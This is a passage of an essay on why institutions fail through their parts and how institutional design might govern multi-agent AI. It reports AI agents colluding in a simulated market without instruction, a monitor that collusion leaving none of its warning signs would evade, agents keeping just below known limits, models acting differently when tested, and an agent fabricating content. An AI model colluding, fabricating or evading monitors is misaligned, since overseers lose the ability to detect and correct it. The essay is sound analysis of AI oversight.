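Horizon sometimes showed losses that had not happened. In 2015, for example, staff at a branch in Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen appeared to freeze, so they pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch now seemed to be £24,000 short.

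Such errors can do great harm even when they are rare. Suppose an accounting system serves 12,000 branches and shows a false loss in one of every 10,000 weekly accounts. It would produce about 62 false losses a year, or more than 800 over 13 years.

In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted on the basis of Horizon data. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but acquitted. Thousands of postmasters lost their posts temporarily or permanently, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the Inquiry reported. Families attribute 13 suicides to false losses shown by Horizon. The Inquiry could not establish the cause of those deaths but considers a connection a real possibility. *We apologise unreservedly*, a later message from the Post Office's chair, reports that 9,100 people had received over £1.2 billion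 in total.

Horizon kept accounts, the contract assigned liability, investigators looked for thieves, and courts heard the evidence they were given. None of them had the task of convicting innocent people, but some of these steps made the error harder to detect later. The Inquiry's chair, a former judge, thinks many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting because their lawyers told them that a conviction for theft would probably mean prison. Each plea looked like confirmation to anyone who trusted Horizon. But if, for example, 80% of guilty defendants and 60% of innocent ones would plead guilty under such pressure, a plea raises the odds of guilt by only a third.

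Up to this point, Horizon resembles the crash, with ordinary steps adding up to something terrible, but it differs greatly in what people knew. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the system was introduced that it could produce false losses. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Postmasters complained almost from the start. In a closing statement to the Inquiry in December 2024, the Post Office said its staff had come to believe that Horizon had no bugs and that any problem was due to the user's error or dishonesty. People who are certain that a system is never wrong will treat every complaint as evidence against whoever made it, so further complaints can't change their minds.

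Each postmaster saw only one branch's losses, but the Post Office received complaints from across the country and could have compared them. The postmasters eventually did this themselves. They formed an alliance in 2009, and about 555 of them later sued. The Post Office stopped prosecuting people on Horizon data in autumn 2013, but it defended the system until 2019, when a High Court judge accepted the postmasters' main arguments in two judgments. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

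Working out who knew what has taken longer still. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and disclosed almost 2.3 million pages of documents to the parties. Its detailed findings on what individuals knew are reserved for later volumes, and by mid-November 2026 it had published only the first. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives have more than 50 people of interest and do not expect to have their files ready before late 2027. The technical fault is well understood, but more than 25 years after Horizon was introduced, investigators are still trying to establish how an organisation came to deny it.

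### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but employers tell the tax office what they paid over a longer period, often a year. Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the employer's figure with what the person had declared. If the person did not explain the difference, software spread the employer's figure evenly over every fortnight in the period and calculated a debt.

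Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the person appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The result is a debt of A$5,850, plus a 10% penalty, although the person owes nothing.

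Officials could have known how unreliable averaging was. In 2014 the department compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The Royal Commission was the public inquiry into the scheme, held after it ended.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the Commission's own overview. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Its staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the pilots, so the department could have foreseen that most debts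 would rest on averaging. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had such debts, 76% of those the online system had processed. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount.

The people who received these notices could not see how the scheme worked, but officials could. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with that law. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the draft proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Commission's findings, the proposal was likely to mislead ministers who did not know its history.

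This resembles the analyst's memo that reached the bank's board as a red square, except that here somebody removed the doubts on purpose. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (2026) reports that one senior official intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015 and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that he failed to notice the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. The Royal Commission could not conclude that two other officials who had helped to remove the wording meant to deceive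 anyone. So the same false sentence passed through people who knew it was misleading, people who may have believed it and people who had no way to tell.

Newspapers were full of wrong debts by January 2017, but averaging continued for almost three more years. Several institutions had the job of catching this sort of error:

- The Ombudsman had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of a report in April 2017, which concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the available information. Ministers then cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful.
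- Members of an appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case and otherwise carried on as before. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so few outsiders noticed.
- In August 2018 a law firm advised, in a draft, that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. Nobody asked for a final version.

Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The department tried to end the first case by recalculating the debt as zero, which would have avoided a ruling. It settled the second only after the government's most senior legal adviser said that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The court made a declaration to the same effect. The minister announced the end of debts based only on averaging on 19 November 2019. The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt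 to save A$1.7 billion. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

In the tribunal cases, control worked in a narrow sense, because people who appealed could get their debts corrected. But correcting each mistake separately may have helped the scheme survive, since it gave the most determined victims less reason to keep fighting.

### Normal accidents

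The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. They inferred from other instruments that the reactor held too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

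Perrow thought that two properties make such accidents likely. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, which leaves little chance to intervene. If a system has both properties, a few minor failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the result will spread before anyone understands what is happening. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

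Better management will not easily solve this, in Perrow's view, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of control. People on the spot need the freedom to investigate a puzzling interaction, but in a tightly coupled process they must follow a set procedure at once. Adding safety devices brings in more parts that can interact. (Bostrom had the same worry about checks and balances.)

Perrow sorted many kinds of organisation by these two properties. As it happens, he included both post offices and welfare agencies.

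| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | post offices, most factories | dams, railways |
| **Complex interactions** | welfare agencies, universities | nuclear plants, chemical plants |

The 2010 crash belongs in the same category as the nuclear plants. One firm's selling rule interacted with other firms' habit of quick resale. Nobody had tested that combination, and events moved too fast for people to intervene. The five-second pause worked by loosening the coupling. The fit isn't perfect, since no part of the futures market had broken as the valve had, but the core of Perrow's idea is an unforeseen interaction between ordinary behaviours.

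Horizon and Robodebt fit Perrow's theory badly. Both organisations had plenty of slack. With Horizon, months or years passed between a false loss and a trial, and Robodebt's officials could have delayed a debt while they telephoned an employer. If loose coupling gives people time to recover from errors, both organisations should have recovered. Robodebt was also not an accident in Perrow's sense, because the income averaging that produced wrong debts was part of the plan.

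The theory is also hard to test. Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so people often judge a system's complexity after it has failed. And a plant that has run safely for 40 years doesn't refute him, since he never said how soon an accident should happen.

### Organisations that rarely fail

While Perrow studied accidents, researchers at Berkeley asked why some dangerous organisations have so few. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes US Navy aircraft carriers, where planes land about a minute apart on a moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Most of the crew are very young, and many leave each year. By Perrow's criteria, serious accidents should be common, but they are rare.

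The researchers' explanation is that these organisations change how they work as the danger rises. On a quiet day a carrier runs by rank and written procedure. When flying is intense, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank, and even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority to halt a landing. La Porte and Consolini's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991) describes how colleagues gather behind an air traffic controller who is getting busy and watch for anything that person might miss. An organisation that can switch between strict procedure and local judgment like this may escape the dilemma that Perrow thought insoluble.

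High-reliability organisations also treat bad news as valuable. In a story often retold in this literature, a sailor admitted losing a tool on an aircraft carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne planes to land elsewhere until they found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

The Post Office did roughly the opposite. A postmaster who reported an unexplained loss risked suspension or prosecution, so many had good reason to hide the next one, and some became guilty of false accounting by doing so. At Human Services, officials left the legal warnings out of the proposal. Research on high reliability is therefore much better than Perrow at describing what both organisations lacked.

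Neither organisation could necessarily have copied the navy. Everyone on a carrier shares the danger, and a mistake on deck is obvious within seconds. A false loss at a branch hurt the postmaster but appeared in the Post Office's books as money owed to it, and nothing in those books revealed the mistake. The research is even less applicable to a stock market, where 250 competing firms have no common goal and no one in command. A patchwork of AI agents from many companies would be more like the market than the ship.

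Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by looking at how the United States managed its nuclear weapons. Nobody had ever set one off by accident, so the record suggested high reliability. But Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed the car's lights to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth, though a defender of high reliability might point out that someone did stop the planes.

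### The trouble with studying failures

People know about the 2010 crash, Horizon and Robodebt because they went wrong, so these cases are a poor guide to how often such systems fail, or even to what makes failure more likely. Suppose 10,000 organisations make decisions with software, and 9,000 of them are opaque and 1,000 transparent. Over ten years 30 have a disaster, and investigators find that 27 of the 30 were opaque. The disaster rate is three in a thousand in both groups, so opacity makes no difference in this example, but nobody could discover that by studying only the 30 disasters.

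The Berkeley researchers had the same problem in reverse, because they chose carriers and control centres for their good records. Organisations that failed might also have had redundancy, constant training and deference to expertise. Searching a successful organisation for near misses, as Sagan did, is better than either method, though it still covers only one organisation.

The software in these cases was also very simple. A rule to sell 9% of the last minute's volume is easy to understand, and so is averaging. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described Robodebt's automation as extremely rigid, a fixed set of rules it could not depart from. So a composite system can be opaque to most of the people in it or affected by it even if every program in it is easy to understand. These cases don't show how much worse the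 opacity would get if some of the components were language models.

Denial explains much of the harm at the Post Office and in Robodebt. If a few senior people had taken the first complaints seriously, Horizon would probably have remained a troublesome accounting system that needed repairs. Because some of the components behaved badly, both cases are weaker evidence that well-behaved components can form a dangerous whole. But the organisations also bear some responsibility. The people who denied the faults depended on what others had told them, trusted a computer more than the person in front of them, and worked in places where structural secrecy kept the complaints separate. Nobody has shown how much each of these contributed.

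In Robodebt, people were more to blame than the software. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, because officers had previously checked each discrepancy before raising a debt. People had chosen to remove those officers to save money.

Nobody has compared any of these systems with its own components under the same conditions, as Shen and colleagues did with AI teams. Kirilenko and colleagues came closest by observing the same traders on ordinary days and during the crash. Their work shows that the outcome depended on the state of the market and not on a change in those traders, but it doesn't show what one trader with the same information would have done alone. The department's 2014 test of averaging compared two ways of calculating a debt, not the whole system with its components.

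### Speed and correction

The fastest of these three systems was corrected by far the soonest, although speed is one reason people worry about composite systems of software. The pause in the futures market came 13 minutes after the first sale, while the Post Office went on prosecuting people for about 13 years and Robodebt ran for more than four.

The exchange had several advantages over the Post Office and Human Services that were unrelated to speed. Everyone can see a price collapse at once, whereas a false debt looks the same as a real one. The exchange also had a rule for pausing already in place, so trading could stop without anyone having to understand the crash, win an argument or admit a mistake. A pause did little harm and was easy to reverse. At the Post Office and Human Services, stopping would have meant admitting that existing convictions or debts were wrong, and the people who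 could have stopped would have had to explain themselves. In both cases it took a court, which had no such stake in the answer, to bring about a stop.

But the exchange's computers corrected only a price. They did not identify the man placing false orders, and he went on trading for years. An automatic stop can also make a panic worse if traders can see it coming. At the start of January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted its stock markets for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed them for the day after a fall of 7%. As prices approached these limits, investors who feared that trading would stop sold faster. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

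## Can institutions make the whole safer than its parts?

Courts eventually corrected both Horizon and Robodebt, although judges are as fallible as postal managers and civil servants. A judge hears two sides that each want to expose the other's errors, must publish reasons, and knows that a higher court may overturn the ruling. Other institutions use similar arrangements, none of which requires unusually good people. Auditors check the accounts of managers they have no reason to trust, and scientists win reputations by showing that a rival's result was wrong. If structure can make a group more reliable than its members, composite systems could be safer than their parts, and the best way to deal with unreliable AI agents might be to put them into well-designed organisations.

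### How unreliable members make a reliable group

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the simplest version of this argument in 1785. Suppose three judges each reach the right verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five judges the figure is 94.2%, and with eleven it is 98.8%.

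If copies of one program always err together, they are right 80% of the time however many copies there are. Most real panels fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Suppose that in half of all cases the judges rely on the same piece of evidence and reach the same verdict, and in the other half they judge independently. Three judges are then right 84.8% of the time, and adding more judges can never raise the figure above 90%. The Horizon case had this weakness, because the investigators, prosecutors and courts that looked like separate safeguards all relied on the same accounts.

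Voting is only one way to get reliability from structure. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) retells Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One assembles all the parts in a single sequence and has to start again after any interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. If each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted, the first watchmaker needs on average about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch and the second about 1,200.

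An organisation that checks its work in stages gains in a similar way, provided it notices its errors. The watchmaker can see when a unit has fallen apart, but an intelligence agency can miss a weak judgment and base later ones on it, as happened with the estimate of Iraq's weapons.

Debate between opponents can also make a weak judge more accurate. Waites cites a 2018 experiment by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose the pixels, each arguing for a different digit. This is encouraging for people who oversee machines, because the judge never saw the whole picture. But each image had one correct answer, unlike many decisions organisations make.

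### Roles in place of trust

Waites built a writing system from AI agents on these principles. An agent called the Composer drafts a document from source material. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and returns it if any claim lacks support. A draft that passes goes to the Critic, which sees the task and the draft but not the sources, and scores the draft from 0 to 100. Good evidence in the sources therefore can't make up for a muddled passage in the draft. If the score is below 85, the Composer revises the draft using both reviewers' comments. A human reviewer could break a rule against looking at the sources, but the Critic has no function for retrieving them.

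The system completed 69% of 474 small writing tasks. The Corroborator rejected 381 of the 733 drafts it checked, or 52%. In the 98 tasks with a full set of scores, the last draft scored an average of 24.9 points higher than the first. Tasks took an average of 4.3 rounds, and a completed task cost 29 US cents in model fees.

One task was impossible because the Composer had to summarise a literature review but had only a page of search results with titles, authors and snippets. The Corroborator rejected the first draft, which invented themes, and the second, which mainly asked for clarification. The third draft only listed what was on the page, and the Critic gave it 28. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and the Critic gave it 85. Both reviewers contributed to this result, since the Corroborator alone would have accepted the useless list.

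The Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication, and a prompt shared by all the agents told them to admit uncertainty, although Waites says nobody had instructed the refusal. The agents could also read theoretical material about institutional design, because the system was helping to write the paper about itself. Still, the instructions had not prevented the invented themes in the first draft, so the reviewers may have enforced a rule that the Composer would otherwise have broken.

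The overall figures are weaker evidence. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of genuine quality control, but a checker that tossed a coin would produce the same split. The project had no funding for an expert panel to judge how many of the verdicts were right. The stopping rule also explains part of the rise in scores, because work ends once a draft reaches 85. If the drafts never improved and the Critic's scores varied at random around 75, with a standard deviation of 12, about one draft in five would pass by luck. Tasks would then take about five rounds and appear to improve by 17 points.

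There was also no comparison group. A single agent that drafted, checked and revised for just as long might have done equally well. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, so the reviewers may have shared some of the Composer's blind spots. A person also supervised the work throughout. Waites acknowledges these limits and proposes a useful test that would compare the system with one whose Critic can retrieve the sources but is told not to.

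The design does address one weakness that Shen and colleagues found in their software teams, where reviewers usually ran the existing tests and approved the work. It gives the Corroborator a single job, the evidence it needs and the power to block a draft.

### Rules with an "or else"

The agents in Waites's system were all working towards the same document. Agents that serve rival firms may profit from breaking a rule, and then a reviewer's comments won't be enough to stop them. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. A norm states who must do what and when, while a rule also states what will happen if they don't. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and written instructions give an AI agent only norms, which it may ignore when they get in the way of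 its goal.

They propose adding rules through a "governance graph", a public record of the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. It also sets out what evidence changes an agent's status and how an agent can regain its earlier status. One program monitors what the agents do and another imposes the penalties. Neither needs information about how the agents work internally.

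For penalties to deter cheating, an agent must expect to lose more by breaking a rule than it gains. If every violation is caught, the fine for an agent that gains *g* by cheating must be more than *g*. If the monitor catches only a fraction *p* of violations, the fine must be more than *g*/*p*. For example, if an agent gains 100 dollars each time it cheats and is caught one time in four, the fine must be more than 400 dollars.

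*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tests the idea in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by an AI agent, decided in every round how much to produce of two products, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms can earn more if each takes one product and leaves the other to its rival. Earlier research had found that language models divide markets this way without being told to collude and without talking to each other.

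The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. With no rules, strong or severe collusion occurred in 71% of runs. A written ban in the agents' prompts only lowered this to 69%. When a monitor could also impose fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, it fell to 24%. Severe collusion alone fell from 50% of runs with no rules to 5.6% with fines. The improvement appeared in all six combinations of models.

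This is a proper comparison, and the effect is large. But the researchers measured collusion by the same two signs the monitor checked for: whether each firm was specialising and whether one firm dominated each product. Two firms that each made half of both products but secretly agreed to make less of everything could have received a perfect score while customers overpaid. The market was also tiny, and the monitor had data on every quantity. In a real economy, *p* would be lower and much harder to estimate.

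Finer distinctions between offences make the institution harder to follow. Pierucci and colleagues estimate that a scheme with two standings needs about three settings, and one with three standings needs about nine. They warn that elaborate schemes may become opaque to the agents and difficult to calibrate.

### From courtrooms to economies of agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply institutional thinking to society as a whole. They expect powerful intelligence to come from "centaurs", their name for actors that combine people and machines. One person may direct many agents, or one AI may serve many people, and somebody might join and leave several such groups in a day. Evans and colleagues doubt that the usual training method, in which people correct a model's answers as a parent corrects a child, can extend to billions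 of agents.

As an alternative, they propose institutional alignment, which means governing agents through lasting roles and norms. They argue that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever fills them. Governments would need AI systems with values of their own, such as fairness or due process, to check other systems. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might examine the risk scores that another branch of government uses. Private systems would in turn check government systems.

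Evans and colleagues are not alarmed that members of a system don't understand the whole. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and they consider the system more intelligent than the scribe. That may be so, but somebody could still check the scribe's accounts by counting the grain in the granary, and nobody can check a loan refusal that way.

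Their essay makes an argument but does not test it. The courtroom is also an awkward example, because the courts that convicted the postmasters had every role filled too.

Tomašev and colleagues, who think general intelligence may first arise from a patchwork of narrower agents, propose a more detailed plan with four layers.

| Layer | What it should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | make harmful behaviour costly or impossible | gated markets, deposits, automatic pauses |
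| Safety of each agent | keep unreliable agents out | resistance to attack, a working off switch |
| Monitoring | catch what the rules miss | human investigators, staged attacks |
| Regulation | provide authority from outside | liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

For example, an agent would pay a deposit before taking a high-stakes job, and lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee for each entry, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.

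Tomašev and colleagues say the layers would protect well if their failures were largely uncorrelated. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous event in ten. If the misses are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if a shared weakness defeats every layer in one event in 100, slightly more than one event in 100 gets through, about a hundred times as many. Using one company's model for the agents, the judges and the monitors would create such a weakness. So would letting powerful people or the agents themselves capture the central registry and off switches. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured them could turn them into weapons.

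The plan also conflicts with the governance graph over how much to keep secret. Pierucci and colleagues want every rule and penalty to be public, so that agents can see that obeying is in their interest and auditors can check the institution. Tomašev and colleagues want some of the monitors' triggers to stay secret, because a capable agent would learn to keep just below any limit it knew about. Both arguments seem right. An institution could publish its rules and penalties but keep secret when and how it inspects, as tax authorities do, though outsiders would then have to trust the inspectors.

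Parts of this plan exist in financial markets, but nobody has implemented all of it. Competition could also undermine it, because thorough checks make an agent slower and more expensive. Safer agents may therefore lose business unless customers will pay extra for certified ones.

### Does a collective with people in it keep human values?

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, argues more simply that a superintelligence formed by linking many people would keep human values, because people would still be doing the thinking. His company, Unanimous AI, sells such a system, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. The system divides a large group into small conversations and places an AI agent in each to carry points between them.

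This view has some merit. People can object to a cruel plan for reasons nobody thought to program, and Robodebt did far more harm after the department removed the officers who had checked each case.

Human membership probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee much. The Post Office had people at every level and still did harm. The discursive dilemma shows that a group can adopt a plan that every one of its members rejects. Members' values also protect outsiders only if the members know and care what happens to those outsiders, and the baker is not a member of the bank. In Rosenberg's system, the agents that carry points between conversations could leave out the doubts attached to those points, as the people who relayed forecasts in Graeber and colleagues' study did. A fair test would be to show members the full record of a discussion afterwards and ask whether they endorse what the group decided.

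### Can overseers keep up?

All these proposals rely on a regulator of some kind, such as a judge, a monitor or a manager, that responds when something goes wrong. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set a limit on what any regulator can achieve. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he called it the law of requisite variety:

*H*(outcomes) ≥ *H*(disturbances) − *H*(responses)

Here *H* measures uncertainty in bits. Sixteen equally likely disturbances carry four bits, and a choice among four responses carries at most two. At least two bits of uncertainty remain, so at least four outcomes are possible.

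We can reach the same conclusion by counting. If 16 different things can be wrong with a loan application, and the lending manager can only approve it, refuse it, ask for documents or send it to a lawyer, then at least one response has to cover four or more problems. Ashby assumed that the same response to two different problems leads to two different outcomes, so those problems lead to at least four different outcomes. To get the same good outcome every time, the manager would need 16 responses.

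The assumption doesn't always hold, and institutions can take advantage of that. A pause in trading, like the one on 6 May 2010, can help in many kinds of trouble. But a bank that stopped all lending would prevent good loans as well as bad ones.

An institution can also reduce the number of disturbances by restricting agents' access. An agent that can read accounts but not move money can't make a wrong payment, whatever it concludes. This is probably the most dependable lesson from Waites's design, since it doesn't rely on anybody's judgment about a draft. But each restriction also stops the agent from doing something useful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this tension, which arises because a market of agents has economic value only if it can affect the outside world.

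People who want to keep the agents' full abilities need more responses than human reviewers can supply at the speed of software. AI overseers might supply enough, since they could read every message and tailor a response to each. Bostrom calculates that layers of such overseers might double the computing bill at most.

Ashby's law sets only a minimum, though, and having many responses doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. An overseer built on the same model as the agent that summarised the baker's file may also fail to flag that the flood was left out. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems might oversee stronger ones, but say this needs more research as the stronger systems approach general intelligence.

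Even a good AI overseer is one more component that people have to understand or trust. Its reports to the bank's directors are also summaries, with the same limits as the analyst's memo. So AI overseers could improve control over the agents while leaving people with less idea of why the system does what it does. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, by contrast, the monitor was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds for four warning signs. Anyone could inspect it, but it would miss any form of collusion that left none of those signs.

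Directors may be able to find out how well an overseer works without understanding it. The bank could add 100 files with known faults to the normal flow and count how many the overseer catches. If it caught 95, its true detection rate for faults of that sort would probably be between 89% and 98%. This test only covers faults that somebody has thought of, and a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Within those limits, the directors would learn more from this test than from a written explanation by the overseer.

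### Who answers for the harm?

When these safeguards fail, somebody has to compensate the victim. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In the baker's case, the contributors include the agent's makers, the loan officer, the manager and whoever set the lending target.

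Shared responsibility also weakens the motive to be careful. Suppose a mistake will cost 100,000 dollars unless one of ten people spends 20,000 to prevent it. If the ten will split the loss equally, each stands to lose 10,000, so no one acting alone has a financial reason to pay, whereas one who had to bear the whole loss would.

List suggests putting responsibility in one place before anything goes wrong. A regulator would allow an autonomous AI system in a high-stakes setting only if the system could be held responsible or its legal representatives took full responsibility for what it did. To be responsible, the system would have to be able to judge right and wrong, have the information it needed and control its own choices. List thinks many systems won't qualify. The owner or operator could then be strictly liable, which means paying for harm even without being at fault, and insurance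 or other assets would have to back that liability. The baker could then claim against the bank for the missing flood without proving which component had left it out.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whom List cites, objects that it is unfair to hold an officer responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions if the officer could not control them. The objection is weaker for a bank, which chooses to use the software, profits from it and can buy insurance. A harder problem for List's proposal is that people can claim only for harm they know about. Many postmasters believed for years that they were the only ones with unexplained losses.

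Victims also need to know whom to sue. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain why this is difficult: an agent can run in several data centres at once, make copies of itself that go on to behave differently, and disappear within seconds. For any harmful act, they want the law to be able to establish which agent did it, what goals that agent had, and which person or company stands behind it.

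Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, or algorithmic corporation, "owned by humans, run by AIs". It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A public register would list its human owners, and the state would issue a digital key that the company's agents would use to identify themselves and spend its money. Since agents need computing power and money to pursue almost any goal, a court could influence them by seizing the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of seizure to make the agent that holds the key careful about which other agents it trusts. A-corps whose agents work against each other would run out of money, while coherent ones would survive.

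This would make it easier to find a defendant, but coherent companies can still do harm, and Critch's Production Web consists of very coherent ones. A company with few assets also has little to lose in court. Suppose an A-corp with 10,000 dollars takes a job that pays 20,000 and has a 5% chance of causing a million dollars of harm. The average harm is 50,000, but the company can lose at most the 30,000 it then owns, or 1,500 on average. Its owners can therefore expect to gain 18,500 from a job that is a bad deal for society. Compulsory insurance, which List's proposal could include, would make the job unprofitable.

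Argentina is already debating a similar law. At the end of May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent the Senate a reform of company law that would recognise "automated companies", whose algorithms or AI agents do their ordinary business without staff. In elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*, an official gives the example of a program that writes news articles, which could be a company itself and be hired by a media company. According to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, an automated company would pay for any damage its agents caused out of its own assets. The ministry behind the bill says in La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina* that AI agents can take real risks only through a structure with its own property and limited liability.

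The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the law can at least make them do so under a name. But they also criticise the bill for providing no digital keys and not requiring disclosure of the owners. It would require a company to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name, but a victim might still be unable to find out whose agent caused the damage.

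Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported on 11 August that the governing party had revived the committee debate on the bill. After further objections, the government decided to amend the provisions on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that the original text allowed boards of directors made up of AI agents, and that the party's leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, now wants each company to have responsible humans. The Senate was still considering the bill in early October, and its wording could change. A named person would give victims somebody to pursue. But if the law holds that person responsible for actions of the company's agents that he or she can't foresee or stop, Sparrow's objection applies again.
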